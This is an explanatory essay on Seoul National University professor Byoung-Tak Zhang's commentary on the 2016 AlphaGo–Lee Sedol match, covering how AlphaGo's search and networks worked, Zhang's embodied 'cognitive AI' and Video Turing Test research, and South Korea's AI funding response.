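# Byoung-Tak Zhang on the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

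## Who is Byoung-Tak Zhang, and what happened in Seoul in March 2016?

Byoung-Tak Zhang (장병탁, also romanised Jang Byung-tak) is a professor of computer science at Seoul National University who works on machine learning and on AI modelled on the brain. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and won four. The Korean press called the public and political reaction the "AlphaGo shock". Zhang used that phrase in print that autumn, and spoke about AI to industry and government audiences in the months after the match.

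### Zhang's career and research

Zhang studied computer engineering at Seoul National University (SNU) and received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Bonn in 1992. According to the CV published by Zhang's own laboratory, the SNU Biointelligence Lab, Zhang then spent three years at GMD, Germany's national research centre for information technology, and became a professor in Seoul in 1997, with adjunct posts in cognitive science and brain science. Zhang also spent a year at MIT's AI laboratory (2003–04) and another at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute (2013–14). Zhang took up the POSCO chair in AI in 2016 and became the first director of SNU's AI institute in 2019.

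The SNU Biointelligence Lab aims to build a machine that perceives, thinks, acts and learns as a person does. Volunteers wear smart glasses, watches and body sensors over long periods as they go about their lives. The researchers then look for the model of the mind that best explains the recordings, intending to build that model into a robot. The lab calls this "cloning" the mind. It also uses cartoons, television dramas and films to study how a brain turns a long series of events into episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Much of the modelling uses what Zhang calls hypernetworks, in which one link can join more than two elements. Hypernetworks are meant to reorganise themselves continuously in response to new experience, without a person labelling the data.

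Zhang worked on other subjects before this programme. The SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Talks and Tutorials Offered by Byoung-Tak Zhang* begins in 1997 with genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection. It then moves to computing with DNA molecules, and to video and robots only from about 2011. No title on the list mentions a board game. On 25 February 2016, thirteen days before the first game in Seoul, Zhang gave a talk in Tokyo called "Cloning Humans to Build Personal AI Robots". Zhang therefore came to AlphaGo as a machine-learning researcher with a separate programme to advance and no record in computer Go.

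### The match

Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles by Google's count, expected to win. Youkyung Lee (2016) of the Associated Press reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that Lee Sedol was sure of beating the program in March, but less sure of doing so a year later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported that on 8 March, the eve of the first game, he still predicted victory but doubted a clean sweep, after an explanation of the algorithm suggested that it might have acquired some human intuition. Lee then lost the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March. He won the fourth on 13 March, when AlphaGo resigned at move 180, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, traced the defeat to a mistake by the program at move 79, which did not show up in the program's own assessment of the game until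 several moves later, as AFP reported in *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016). AlphaGo won a close final game on 15 March, making the score 4–1. Lee still would not call the machine superior, according to R&D World's *Game Not Over?* (2016). Tens of millions of people in China had watched the games live, and sales of Go boards jumped in South Korea.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

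Go is a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simple, but the number of possible games is enormous. Kim Seok-won, a researcher at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, put it at about 250 to the power of 150, or 10 to the power of 360, in slides from the week after the match, Kim (김, 2016), *알파고의 능력은 어디에서 오는가?* ("Where does AlphaGo's ability come from?"). Chess programs had succeeded by looking ahead move by move, assuming best play on both sides and skipping lines that could not affect the result. In Go, each position opens too many branches for such a search to get deep enough, as the Taiwanese magazine 數理人文 explained in 2016. It is also harder to tell who is ahead partway through a game, because Go has no shortcut like counting the pieces in chess,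 which gives a rough idea. *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, an institute report from the month before the match by Kim, Ahn and Chu (김, 안 and 추, 2016), named both obstacles as the reason people had expected humans to stay ahead for some time.

DeepMind's answer, published in *Nature* in January 2016, was to train neural networks for the two jobs that a full search could not do. One narrows down the moves worth considering, and the other judges a position without playing it out.

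The first is the policy network. DeepMind took about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server and trained a 13-layer network to predict the move the human had made. On positions outside the training set, the network predicted correctly 57% of the time, against about 44% for the best earlier systems. It outputs a probability for every legal move. The search also needed a faster predictor, so DeepMind trained a cruder one that was right only 24% of the time but could pick a move in two millionths of a second instead of three thousandths.

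The next stage of training was reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. The copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The stronger copy then generated the training data for the value network, which takes a position and outputs one number estimating who will win. DeepMind had first tried training it on complete human games, but the network memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome, so the network could score well in training without learning to judge positions. DeepMind avoided this by having the program play about 30 million games against itself and taking only one position from each.

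During a match, the program took its candidate moves from the original policy network, which had learned from humans. The self-trained copy was the better player, but the original worked better inside the search. DeepMind guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. Self-play contributed to the program's strength in a match through the value network instead.

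Monte Carlo tree search combined these parts. Kim traces the technique in Go to Crazy Stone, a program that Rémi Coulom wrote in 2006. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On each pass, the program follows moves down the tree to the edge of what it has explored and evaluates the position there in two ways. It gets an estimate from the value network, and it plays the game out to the end at high speed with the crude predictor to see who wins. It weights the two results equally and passes their average back up to every move along the path. Once the search has taken a branch at the edge 40 times, it adds the position that the branch leads to. DeepMind also tried versions that used only the value network or only the fast playouts, and the equal mixture beat them in at least 95% of games.

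On the way down the tree, the program picks at each position the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + c × P(*a*) × √N ÷ (1 + n(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average result of all earlier passes through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(*a*) is how often the search has already tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second half of the formula is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, so in the long run the choice of move depends on the average results.

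In this example, the search has two candidate moves, A and B, and c is 1. The numbers are invented, and the counts are far smaller than in a real search. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2. The search has tried A 11 times and B 5 times, so N is 16 and its square root is 4.

| | Move | Tries | Average result Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pass | A | 11 | 0.100 | 0.200 | **0.300** |
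| | B | 5 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| After the pass | A | 12 | 0.058 | 0.190 | 0.249 |
| | B | 5 | 0.150 | 0.137 | **0.287** |

B has done better so far, but A has the higher score because the policy network strongly favours it, so the program tries A again. Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at +0.2, slightly favourable, and the fast playout ends in a loss, scored as −1. The average of the two, −0.4, lowers A's average from 0.100 to 0.058. The extra visit also reduces A's bonus, so the program tries B next.

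After many thousands of passes, the program plays the move it has tried most often. This count is more reliable than the average result, because a move tried only a few times can have a high average by luck.

The method can fail when the policy network gives a strong reply a very low probability. The search then hardly visits that reply, and the program overestimates its position until the reply is played. This is a plausible explanation of game four, in which AlphaGo's mistake came directly after an unexpected move by Lee, although Hassabis did not give a cause in his tweet.

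The *Nature* paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, not the later one that played Lee in Seoul. Chu Hyung-seok, one of the institute report's three contributors, distinguishes the two in the slides *AlphaGo에서 AlphaStar까지, 그간의 기술 변화와 정책 동향* (추, 2019). The version that played Lee ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. For the earlier version, Chu gives a maximum of 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while an English-language explainer from POSTECH, a Korean science university, gives 1,202 and 176. Both pairs of figures come from DeepMind, which tested the program on machines of several sizes and used the smaller of these two against Fan. The Seoul version kept the basic design, but the percentages above are for the 2015 program.

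### The record of Zhang's commentary

Zhang's earliest known discussion of the match is a preface published six months later in the autumn issue of *서울공대지* (2016), a quarterly that Seoul National University's College of Engineering and its alumni association send to some 15,000 graduates, companies and public bodies. The issue also carried four articles by his colleagues on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Zhang's preface is a one-page history of AI since 1956, with two sentences near the end on AlphaGo's win and the shock to industry, and a passing mention of AlphaGo in the closing paragraph.

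No press interview, broadcast or column by Zhang from March 2016 has been found. One may well exist, since the match displaced even North Korean threats from the headlines that week, and the laboratory's selection of Zhang's talks in Korea goes back only to April 2017. Several other items from 2016 can be traced by title and date. They show Zhang addressing audiences interested in industry and policy, and two date from between the match and the preface, but their titles are poor evidence of what Zhang said about AlphaGo.

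The later sources are interviews. Asia Economy reporter Seungjin Lee spoke to Zhang about jobs in June 2020 for *Do Not Fear the AI Era*, and the reporter, not Zhang, brings up Go at the start. In Seoul National University's *Humans and AI Will Live and Evolve Together*, which is undated but must be later than ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Zhang directly compares ChatGPT with AlphaGo. By the time of both interviews, Zhang had been running a large AI institute for some time and knew how the field had developed since the match.

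| Date | Item | Reference to AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Lecture on global AI industry trends and Korea's response, IT 21 Global Conference | None in the title |
| August 2016 | Lecture on "smart machines" and intelligent information technology, at an event of the state research-funding agency IITP | None in the title |
| September 2016 | Preface in the magazine of the Seoul National University College of Engineering | Yes, by Zhang |
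| 2 November 2016 | Talk, "Internet of Cognitive Things", KGLOBAL 2016 | None in the title |
| December 2016 | Article on AI robots as a platform for the "fourth industrial revolution", in the magazine *기술과 경영* ("Technology and Management") | None in the title |
| 2016, month unknown | *호모 컨버전스* ("Homo Convergence"), a book on the same "revolution" with Kwon Ho-jeong, Kwon Young-sun and others | None in the title |
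| January 2017 | Seminar on AI and future software policy, at the science ministry | None in the title |
| June 2020 | Interview with Seungjin Lee | Go, raised by the reporter |
| After November 2022 | Interview with Seoul National University | Yes, by Zhang |

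## What did Zhang say the match showed about machine intelligence?

Only a few sentences of Zhang's comments on AlphaGo's abilities are known, and the most substantial date from more than six years after the match. In them, Zhang credits the win to learning. He says AlphaGo mastered Go, a harder game than chess, because it could gain experience, whereas older programs relied on knowledge that people had put in. Zhang thinks AI still lacks a body and senses through which to learn about the world, a theme of his talks since before the match.

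### Before the match and in 2016

In July 2015 Zhang gave a talk titled "Learning through experimentation: The missing ingredient for human-level artificial intelligence" at a cognitive science workshop. Another talk, eight days earlier, was titled "Reverse Engineering the Embodied Mind by Human Robotics". The SNU Biointelligence Lab lists only the titles, but the first shows that Zhang thought AI research was neglecting learning by trying things out. Six months later AlphaGo partly addressed this gap, since it improved by playing against itself, though only on a simulated board.

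Lee Sedol suspected before the first game that AlphaGo had something like human intuition. Zhang is not known to have commented on this in 2016 or later. The part of AlphaGo closest to what players mean by intuition is the policy network, which picks out promising moves before the program has calculated anything.

Zhang's brief preface of September 2016 also does not discuss whether the program won by learning or by sheer computing power. His later interviews give his account of what learning contributed.

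### Cognitive AI

Zhang was using the name "cognitive AI" by January 2018, for a talk in Tübingen subtitled "Beyond Symbolism and Connectionism Toward Human-Level Intelligence". Symbolism is the older tradition of AI, in which people write down facts and rules and the program reasons with them. Connectionism trains networks of simple units on examples, and deep learning is its modern form. AlphaGo drew on both, using neural networks to guide a tree search, so going beyond them presumably meant going beyond AlphaGo as well. The title of a talk in August 2019, "AI as Perception-Action-Cognition Systems", defined the alternative.

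Zhang explains his reasoning most fully in an interview that Seoul National University published after ChatGPT's release. He starts from a language model, which has learned from text alone. He argues that to tell a cup from a bucket, AI has to learn what they look like as well as what people call them, so it needs training on images. Images let it classify objects, but in his view understanding takes a wider range of experience, including sound. Zhang thinks AI needs a physical body with sensors to get that experience, so that it can learn for itself by perceiving and acting. One of his goals is a robot that can pick out a banana from several fruits on a table and bring it to him.

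The last step is the weakest, because a camera and a microphone can supply sight and sound without a body. A body adds the ability to change the scene and learn from the result. A robot that tips a cup learns whether there was anything in it, and one that squeezes a banana too hard learns that it used too much force. Recordings contain many such events, but a program that learns from them cannot choose which to try next. This is the best argument for embodied learning, though Zhang does not make it explicitly in the interview.

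Zhang is not known to have applied the argument to Go, but it applies easily. A Go program needs no perception, because it receives the exact contents of all 361 points on the board. It hardly needs to act either. In Seoul, a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, placed AlphaGo's stones. Each legal move has exactly the effect the rules prescribe, so the program can work out the next position without error and practise millions of games without touching a board. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages, because a cup may be hidden behind a pan and may slip when the robot picks it up.

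Even Go's rules are less exact than this suggests. In a UNIST Magazine interview (2017), the physicist Kim Jae-up, who had written a book on the subject, complained that the existing rules defined terms poorly and did not settle clearly when a game was over. Human players can usually agree on the result, but a program that learns from its own games needs a winner every time, so its programmers choose a version of the rules that a computer can score mechanically. They have no comparable way to write exact rules for housework.

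"Analysis of AlphaGo" was the first of two projects in Seoul National University's *4190.408 Artificial Intelligence (Spring 2019)*, an undergraduate-style survey course that Zhang taught from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Students received the project two days after the lecture on adversarial search, or planning against an opponent, and nearly eight weeks before the first lecture on neural networks. Vision and robotics got one lecture each at the end. This order mostly follows the textbook's chapters, so it is weak evidence of how Zhang ranked search against learning, but the project does show that he considered AlphaGo worth analyzing three years after the match.

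### The Video Turing Test

Zhang proposed the Video Turing Test as an alternative to Go for measuring human-level intelligence. It was the subject of a talk in Bonn in January 2018 and of a research project that he led. The test is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In Zhang's version, the conversation is about a video that the person and the machine have watched. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Video Turing Test (VTT)* describes a blind comparison in which the AI does well to the extent that judges cannot distinguish its understanding of the story from a human viewer's.

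The researchers chose television drama and films because following a story takes several abilities at once. *Projects*, from the university's AI institute (AIIS), lists sight that can separate meaningful actions from meaningless ones, hearing that can separate sound from noise, and the ability to reason about a span of time. The viewer also has to recognise a character from one scene to the next and work out why one event led to another. A Go player can choose a move from the current position alone, but the meaning of a scene in a drama may depend on something a character did an hour earlier.

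Most of the practical work went into DramaQA, a set of questions the team built from the Korean series *Another Miss Oh*. It has 17,983 question-answer pairs on 23,928 video clips. The team also annotated 217,308 images with the characters' positions, behaviour and emotions, and marked in the scripts whom each pronoun refers to. The questions have four levels of difficulty, modelled on stages in a child's cognitive development. The easiest require a single fact from a single shot, while the hardest require explaining a cause by connecting events across a whole scene.

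DramaQA is easier to run than the blind test, but it measures less. Its questions are multiple choice, so a computer can mark them, and a program may be able to answer some correctly from the script alone. The blind test requires open conversation and human judges. *Toward a Human-Level Video Understanding Intelligence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which Zhang co-wrote, sets the goal of building an agent that can watch clips and talk with a person about the story. It justifies the test on the grounds that there are no adequate ways to measure progress, and proposes a system, VINCENT, to put the test into practice.

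Zhang's cognitive AI is supposed to join perception, action and thought, but the Video Turing Test doesn't test action. The contestant only watches and talks, so a program with no body could pass. If one did, that would be evidence against the view that understanding needs a body, unless it turned out that only programs trained in robots could pass.

### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In June 2020, Zhang told Seungjin Lee of Asia Economy that AI first imitates human experience and then, through deep learning, learns by itself. The 2016 version of AlphaGo developed in the same order, learning first from records of human games and then from games against itself. Zhang said it was only a matter of time before AI surpassed people in specific fields, but he expected this to take longer for physical work, such as cleaning restrooms, because the software would need hardware able to do the work.

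Zhang compared AlphaGo directly with ChatGPT in the Seoul National University interview, after November 2022. He said AlphaGo attracted attention, but people saw it as a technology for experts, whereas anyone can use language. Earlier chatbots had failed, but ChatGPT could write at length because it had learned from an enormous amount of text, and people could use it directly in their daily life and work.

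This point is more about the public than about intelligence. Few people who watched Lee Sedol lose could have tried AlphaGo, let alone judged its moves, but anyone can see whether a chatbot has answered a question. Zhang was much less impressed by what ChatGPT understood. He put AI's visual ability at an elementary level, said it could not tell at a glance whether the conversation in the room was an interview, a seminar or a discussion, and described ChatGPT as playing with words. According to the interview, AI could solve problems from South Korea's university entrance exam but had trouble making coffee or cleaning a room.

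Zhang comes closest to a verdict on the match later in the interview, in a passage that lacks an opening quotation mark but appears to continue his answer. Early researchers expected a computer to beat people at chess within 10 to 20 years, but it took 47. Go may be the harder game, yet AI learned it quickly because AI had moved from adding existing knowledge to what Zhang calls "AI that experiences".

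The contrast between the two games is too simple. The 47 years presumably run from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, 48 years before the match in Seoul, so by a similar count the two games took about equally long. Progress in Go was fast in the last stretch, after researchers applied deep learning to the game, and Zhang explains that part well.

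### How the argument has held up

AlphaGo Zero is the best test of that explanation. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it started by playing at random. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol. It ran on four TPUs in that match, while the older version ran on 48.

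The result strongly supports Zhang's view that experience mattered more than knowledge supplied by people. It also shows that AlphaGo's strength did not come only from the amount of hardware used during a game, although the millions of practice games took a great deal of computing. But it counts against what Zhang told Asia Economy in 2020, if he meant that AI always begins by imitating people, because AlphaGo Zero had skipped that stage almost three years earlier. In the same experiments, a network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but still lost to it.

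AlphaGo Zero is not evidence for or against the idea that AI needs a body, because the rules of Go generate all the experience a program could need. Language models are more relevant. In September 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT's paying users submit images, and models that combine text and pictures can now readily describe the kind of scene that Zhang said AI could not make out, an ability they learned from stored data. Zhang's argument that AI had to move beyond words to images has held up well, but the further step to a body looks less necessary than it did.

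In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its main library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude has no body, so the proof makes it hard to maintain that AI needs one to reason at the highest human level, or that a language model can only play with words.

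Zhang could reply that mathematics resembles Go because a proof follows exact rules and a computer can check every step, so a model can practise on problems and learn reliably whether it has succeeded. The comparison is partly right, but a Go player chooses from at most 361 points, while a mathematician has to decide which ideas to introduce, and no set of rules lists them. Zhang might also say that Claude drew on the experience of people with bodies by learning from text they wrote. He would then be conceding that a machine can get at least some of what it needs second-hand.

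Housework has had no comparable breakthrough, so Zhang's expectations about it have held up better. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a similar point in 1988, when he observed that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. But a robot's trouble with cleaning doesn't prove that it lacks understanding, because weak hands or too little training data would produce the same failure. Zhang himself blamed the hardware in 2020.

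Zhang now expects robots to enter the home. Lee Soo-hwa quotes him as saying "The appliance of the future is a humanoid" in *AI gets a body, and capital changes its gaze*, a newspaper column on Korean investment in robotics. Lee Soo-hwa also points to LG Electronics' new line of actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, and to a reported valuation of about 30 trillion won ($19.6 billion) for the robot maker Boston Dynamics. These are signs of what companies and investors expect, but they do not establish that a humanoid can clean a restroom.

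### The match as a Turing test

Another Korean researcher, Kim Ji-yeon (김지연, 2017), thought Go had already provided a kind of Turing test. Kim's *알파고 사례 연구* ("AlphaGo case study") treats the match as an "extended Turing test". Kim, a research professor at Korea University with a doctorate in science and technology studies, starts from the work of sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that human intelligence is social and that Turing's test is meant to tell members of a society from outsiders. A machine that passes has become indistinguishable from a member, if only in one kind of performance.

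Kim assigns all three roles in Turing's game. AlphaGo is the player who tries to mislead the judge, and Lee Sedol is the player who testifies truthfully to being human. The spectators are the judges, and they draw on social knowledge absorbed over many years. Kim treats their approval as the result of the test and holds that AlphaGo's technical performance did not matter. Zhang looks for intelligence in what a machine can perceive, do and learn, so for him an audience could be wrong about it.

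Kim's reading explains why a board game could unsettle people who had no interest in search algorithms, which Zhang's does not. But unlike the judge in Turing's test, the spectators in Seoul knew throughout which player was the machine. Kim's reading also fits poorly with Zhang's later recollection of the public mood. If people saw AlphaGo as a technology for experts, they may have been amazed by its play without accepting it as one of their own.

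## What did Zhang want Korea to do, and what did the country do?

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government promised about one trillion won for AI. Nobody has found a record of Zhang asking for it. In his 2016 comments, he described Korean AI as already doing well. His only advice to the government whose content is known dates from 2020, when he called for AI education and for ways to settle disputes between employers and workers over the use of AI.

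### Zhang on Korean research

In *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, Zhang (2016) wrote that AI in Korea was "currently prospering". The article appeared in the American quarterly *AI Magazine* on 4 July, less than four months after the match. In the abstract he cited regular press reports about personal robots and self-driving cars, the IT industry's investment in deep learning, and new funding programmes in AI and cognitive science from the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning. He linked those programmes to two government slogans, "Creative Economy" and "Software Centric Society", and did not mention AlphaGo. Both slogans are older than the match. Park Geun-hye took office as president in 2013 promising a creative economy. Zhang may also have finished the text before March, since editors of quarterlies work months ahead.

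He added that the field had gone through ups and downs in Korea, as elsewhere. A researcher who has lived through the downs has good reason to care about how long funding lasts as well as how much arrives at once, but Zhang did not press that point in the abstract. In June 2016 he lectured on how Korea should respond to the global AI industry. The text of the lecture would probably show what he wanted Korea to do at the time, but only its title is known.

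In June 2020 Zhang told Asia Economy that the world's entry into the AI era could be Korea's greatest opportunity. He wanted the country to apply AI in every field and the government to organise education, but he did not ask for research money.

Zhang gave his views on universities and companies in his interview with Seoul National University after ChatGPT's release, when he was director of its AI institute, AIIS. More than 300 professors from 62 departments were then working with the institute. Seven companies had signed membership agreements, and Zhang said AIIS researched basic technologies to suit their needs. He also valued colleagues outside engineering, and said that two hours with a philosophy professor had sometimes resolved a question he'd had for years. He did not explain how AIIS balances work for companies against long-term research such as his own on human-level AI. Companies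 usually want results sooner than such research can produce them.

### The AlphaGo shock

The public mood in March 2016 was much darker than Zhang's article. The South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* (2017) recalled a headline about AI's "horrifying evolution" and a Go correspondent's remark that many people had been drinking the night before. SBS Biz's *미래의 승자는 인류일까 인공지능일까* ("Will the winner of the future be humanity or AI?", 2016) described how the belief that Go, at least, belonged to people had collapsed. Yang Jae-ho, secretary-general of the Korea Baduk Association, told the broadcaster that the match had been a little unfair because Lee knew nothing about AlphaGo when he played.

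Commentators soon turned from the game to the economy. On 14 March, the day before the final game, Hyundai Research Institute's *AI시대, 한국의 현주소는?* (2016) ("Where does Korea stand in the age of AI?") urged the country not to fall behind. Two days later, the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo ran an editorial, published in English by Korea JoongAng Daily as *The AlphaGo shock*. It blamed Korea's lag on "blind adherence" to an industrial structure built on hardware, especially memory chips. It said government and industry still dismissed software, as their prejudice against the gaming industry proved. The example was a good one because Demis Hassabis had designed video games before founding DeepMind. The newspaper called for a long-term plan, a change in the law to speed up research investment, and AI lessons for young people.

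Korea kept its hardware industry in the years that followed. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) found that semiconductors made up nearly 19% of exports in 2022, more than any other industry, and that Korea had half the world's capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory. AI systems need many such chips, so the industry that the editorial treated as a distraction turned out to be one of Korea's main assets in AI. The editorial's complaint is more justified for research and people. Korea ranked third in the world in AI patents filed between 2010 and 2021 but only eleventh in research papers.

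The supply of engineers was a problem too. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that the number of engineers able to develop software had been falling for more than ten years and had only recently begun to recover. Six years later, McFaul and colleagues still expected demand for AI specialists to outpace supply, although Korea produced more engineering graduates relative to its population than the United States, China or India. Women earned 12% of the doctorates in AI-related fields in 2021, so part of the shortage came from how few women entered the field.

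### One trillion won

The government planned to spend the one trillion won by 2020. McFaul and colleagues convert the sum to $863 million. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to 200 billion won, or roughly $173 million, a year. Investors put 16 times that yearly amount, $2.76 billion, into privately held Korean AI companies in 2021. The two kinds of spending serve different purposes, but the comparison shows that the sum promised in March, though large for a research programme, was small for an industry.

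It is harder to say how much of the money was new. The best evidence comes from Lee Dong-wook (이), a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans public research. On 10 August 2016 a government strategy meeting chose AI as one of five growth engines and approved an AI project worth 768 billion won. If that project was part of the March plan, it made up about three quarters of it. If it was separate, the two promises together came to nearly 1.8 trillion won. Adding them without knowing which is true could count the same money twice.

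Lee Dong-wook also described how ministries and companies competed fiercely for grants once they saw the sums on offer, and how some relabelled existing projects as AI. This was easy because the field is so broad. His survey of public spending counted machine learning and computer vision as core AI technologies, but it also included sensors, big data and high-performance computing as supporting technologies, and brain science as a foundation. Under a definition like that, a sensor project from 2015 can become an AI project in 2017, which raises the AI budget without any change in the work. No published breakdown of the trillion won into new and relabelled money has come to light, so the full sum is best treated as an upper limit on new spending.

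The plan included a research institute backed by Samsung, LG Electronics, Naver and Hyundai Motor. Gong (공, 2017) reports in *국내외 AI 정책 방향과 시사점* ("AI policy at home and abroad") that it opened in October 2016 as the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), and that a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society" followed in December. ETNews had reported in May 2016 that a committee under the prime minister had added AI to the national technology strategy, with language and vision technology due on the market by 2018 and special-purpose chips between 2019 and 2021. Officials also wanted AI in use at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang.

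### Was the plan rushed?

The government's trillion-won announcement, made two days after the match, invites suspicion. Park Dae-keun told the South China Morning Post that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match and that the government had paid little attention to it before. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at KAIST, a science university, saw a gap between the technology and what newspapers wrote about it. He also saw little real change after 18 months, though he was glad that officials and companies had begun to see AI's importance. There was also little research on the policy questions. Sung and Hwang (성 and 황, 2017) set out to review it in *지능정보시대의 전망과 정책대응 방향 모색* ("Prospects for the intelligent information age and policy responses"), but they found fewer empirical studies than they had expected and had to rely mainly on major reports.

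President Park Geun-hye openly credited the shock of the match with persuading Koreans of "the importance of AI before it is too late", as McFaul and colleagues quote her. On this view, it was right to act quickly because public attention would fade and other countries were also acting. China adopted a three-year AI plan in May 2016 and the United States published a national research strategy that October, so Korea was only a few months ahead of them.

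Park Dae-keun was also wrong to suggest that officials had ignored AI until the match. ETRI, the state electronics research institute, spent August to December 2015 on a study for the national science and technology advisory council, published as Oh Jin-tae (오, 2015), *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* ("Raising national competitiveness and commercialisation in AI"). A policy article submitted in February 2016, Kim Byung-woon (김, 2016), *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* ("AI trends and national policy proposals"), called for long-term basic research, better coordination within government, changes to the law and more trained staff. JoongAng Ilbo made several of the same demands a month later. The match probably determined when the government made its announcement, and perhaps how much it promised, but people inside the system had already worked out much of the agenda. Neither publication justifies the figure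 of one trillion won or answers Lee Dong-wook's complaint about relabelled projects.

Later governments kept the commitment. The 2019 National AI Strategy aimed to make Korea the world's third most digitally competitive country by 2030, up from tenth. By 2023, ten leading universities were offering AI graduate programmes with state funding. In April 2026, ten years after the match, the science ministry signed an agreement with Google DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, to use AI in scientific research (Google DeepMind, 2026). At the signing, Deputy Prime Minister Bae said that AlphaGo had ushered in the era of AI, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*.

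### Did Zhang influence policy?

Zhang was an established professor in the relevant field, he spoke to officials, and his career advanced while the field was receiving money. These facts make his influence plausible, but proving it would take more specific evidence, such as a seat on an advisory body, testimony at a hearing, or an official document that adopted one of his proposals. The order of events helps narrow down what he could have affected.

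| Date | Government | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2015 | ETRI studies AI policy for the national advisory council | Talk on robots and society (November) |
| 17 March 2016 | Promise of one trillion won | No known comment |
| June 2016 | – | Lecture on Korea's response to global AI |
| August 2016 | Approval of the 768 billion won project | Lecture at an event of the funding agency IITP |
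| October 2016 | AIRI opens | – |
| December 2016 | Long-term plan | Magazine article on AI robots |
| January 2017 | – | Seminar for the science ministry's software policy bureau |
| 2017 | – | Becomes director of the Video Intelligence Center |
| 2019 | National AI Strategy | Becomes first director of AIIS |

The January 2017 seminar, listed in the references of *인공지능과 스마트머신* (2017) ("AI and smart machines"), is Zhang's most direct recorded contact with policymakers. It took place a month after the long-term plan, too late to shape it. His June 2016 lecture came early enough to have influenced the August project, but he gave it at an industry conference, so it is weak evidence that he influenced a decision made at a government strategy meeting.

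Other people held the posts from which a professor could steer policy. By 2019 the head of AIRI was Kim Jin-hyung (김, 2019), an emeritus professor at KAIST who had earlier run the Software Policy & Research Institute. Sungroh Yoon, an electrical engineer at Zhang's university, chaired the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution from 2020 to 2022, according to his laboratory's staff page, Seoul National University's *People*. Zhang's page at the SNU Biointelligence Lab lists no comparable government position. Professors usually list such posts, so the omission is some evidence that he held none, although a short CV can easily leave out a working group or a private consultation.

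Zhang directed the Video Intelligence Center, whose subject was close to that of his Video Turing Test, from 2017 until December 2021. The centre opened the year after the match, so he may have benefited from a growing budget. But the laboratory's page does not name a sponsor, and even a government grant would show only that an agency wanted the research. The same caution applies to the chair in AI, paid for by the steelmaker POSCO, that he took up in 2016. His work had attracted interest before the match, and he presented research on human-level machine learning at programme reviews of the US Air Force's research office in 2013 and 2014. In his July 2016 article, Zhang praised new public funding for AI and cognitive science. He worked in both fields, so he had a stake in the programmes he described.

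AIIS is the clearest case of Zhang changing an institution. As its first director, he led work to bring the university's scattered AI researchers together and connect them with companies. It opened more than three years after the match, in the same year as the National AI Strategy. National policy could have encouraged the university to create AIIS, or the university could equally have acted for its own reasons, but neither would make AIIS a result of what Zhang said about AlphaGo.

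### Fear of machines and job losses

Zhang discussed the social effects of AI before the match, in a November 2015 talk in Seoul titled "Autonomous AI Robots and Their Impacts on Future Society". His recorded views on employment date from June 2020, when he told Lee that there was no need to fear AI.

Zhang accepted that many people would lose their jobs. Simple, repetitive work would go first, he said, and expertise would not protect everyone, since AI could already interpret medical images. Physical work, including some manufacturing, would last longer. He also predicted that jobs people avoid and AI cannot do, such as sanitation, would become well paid.

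That prediction depends on how many people compete for the work. If offices stop hiring, some of those who would have worked there will apply for cleaning jobs, and employers will have less reason to raise wages. Even with a shortage of robots, pay rises only if people can still afford to turn such jobs down.

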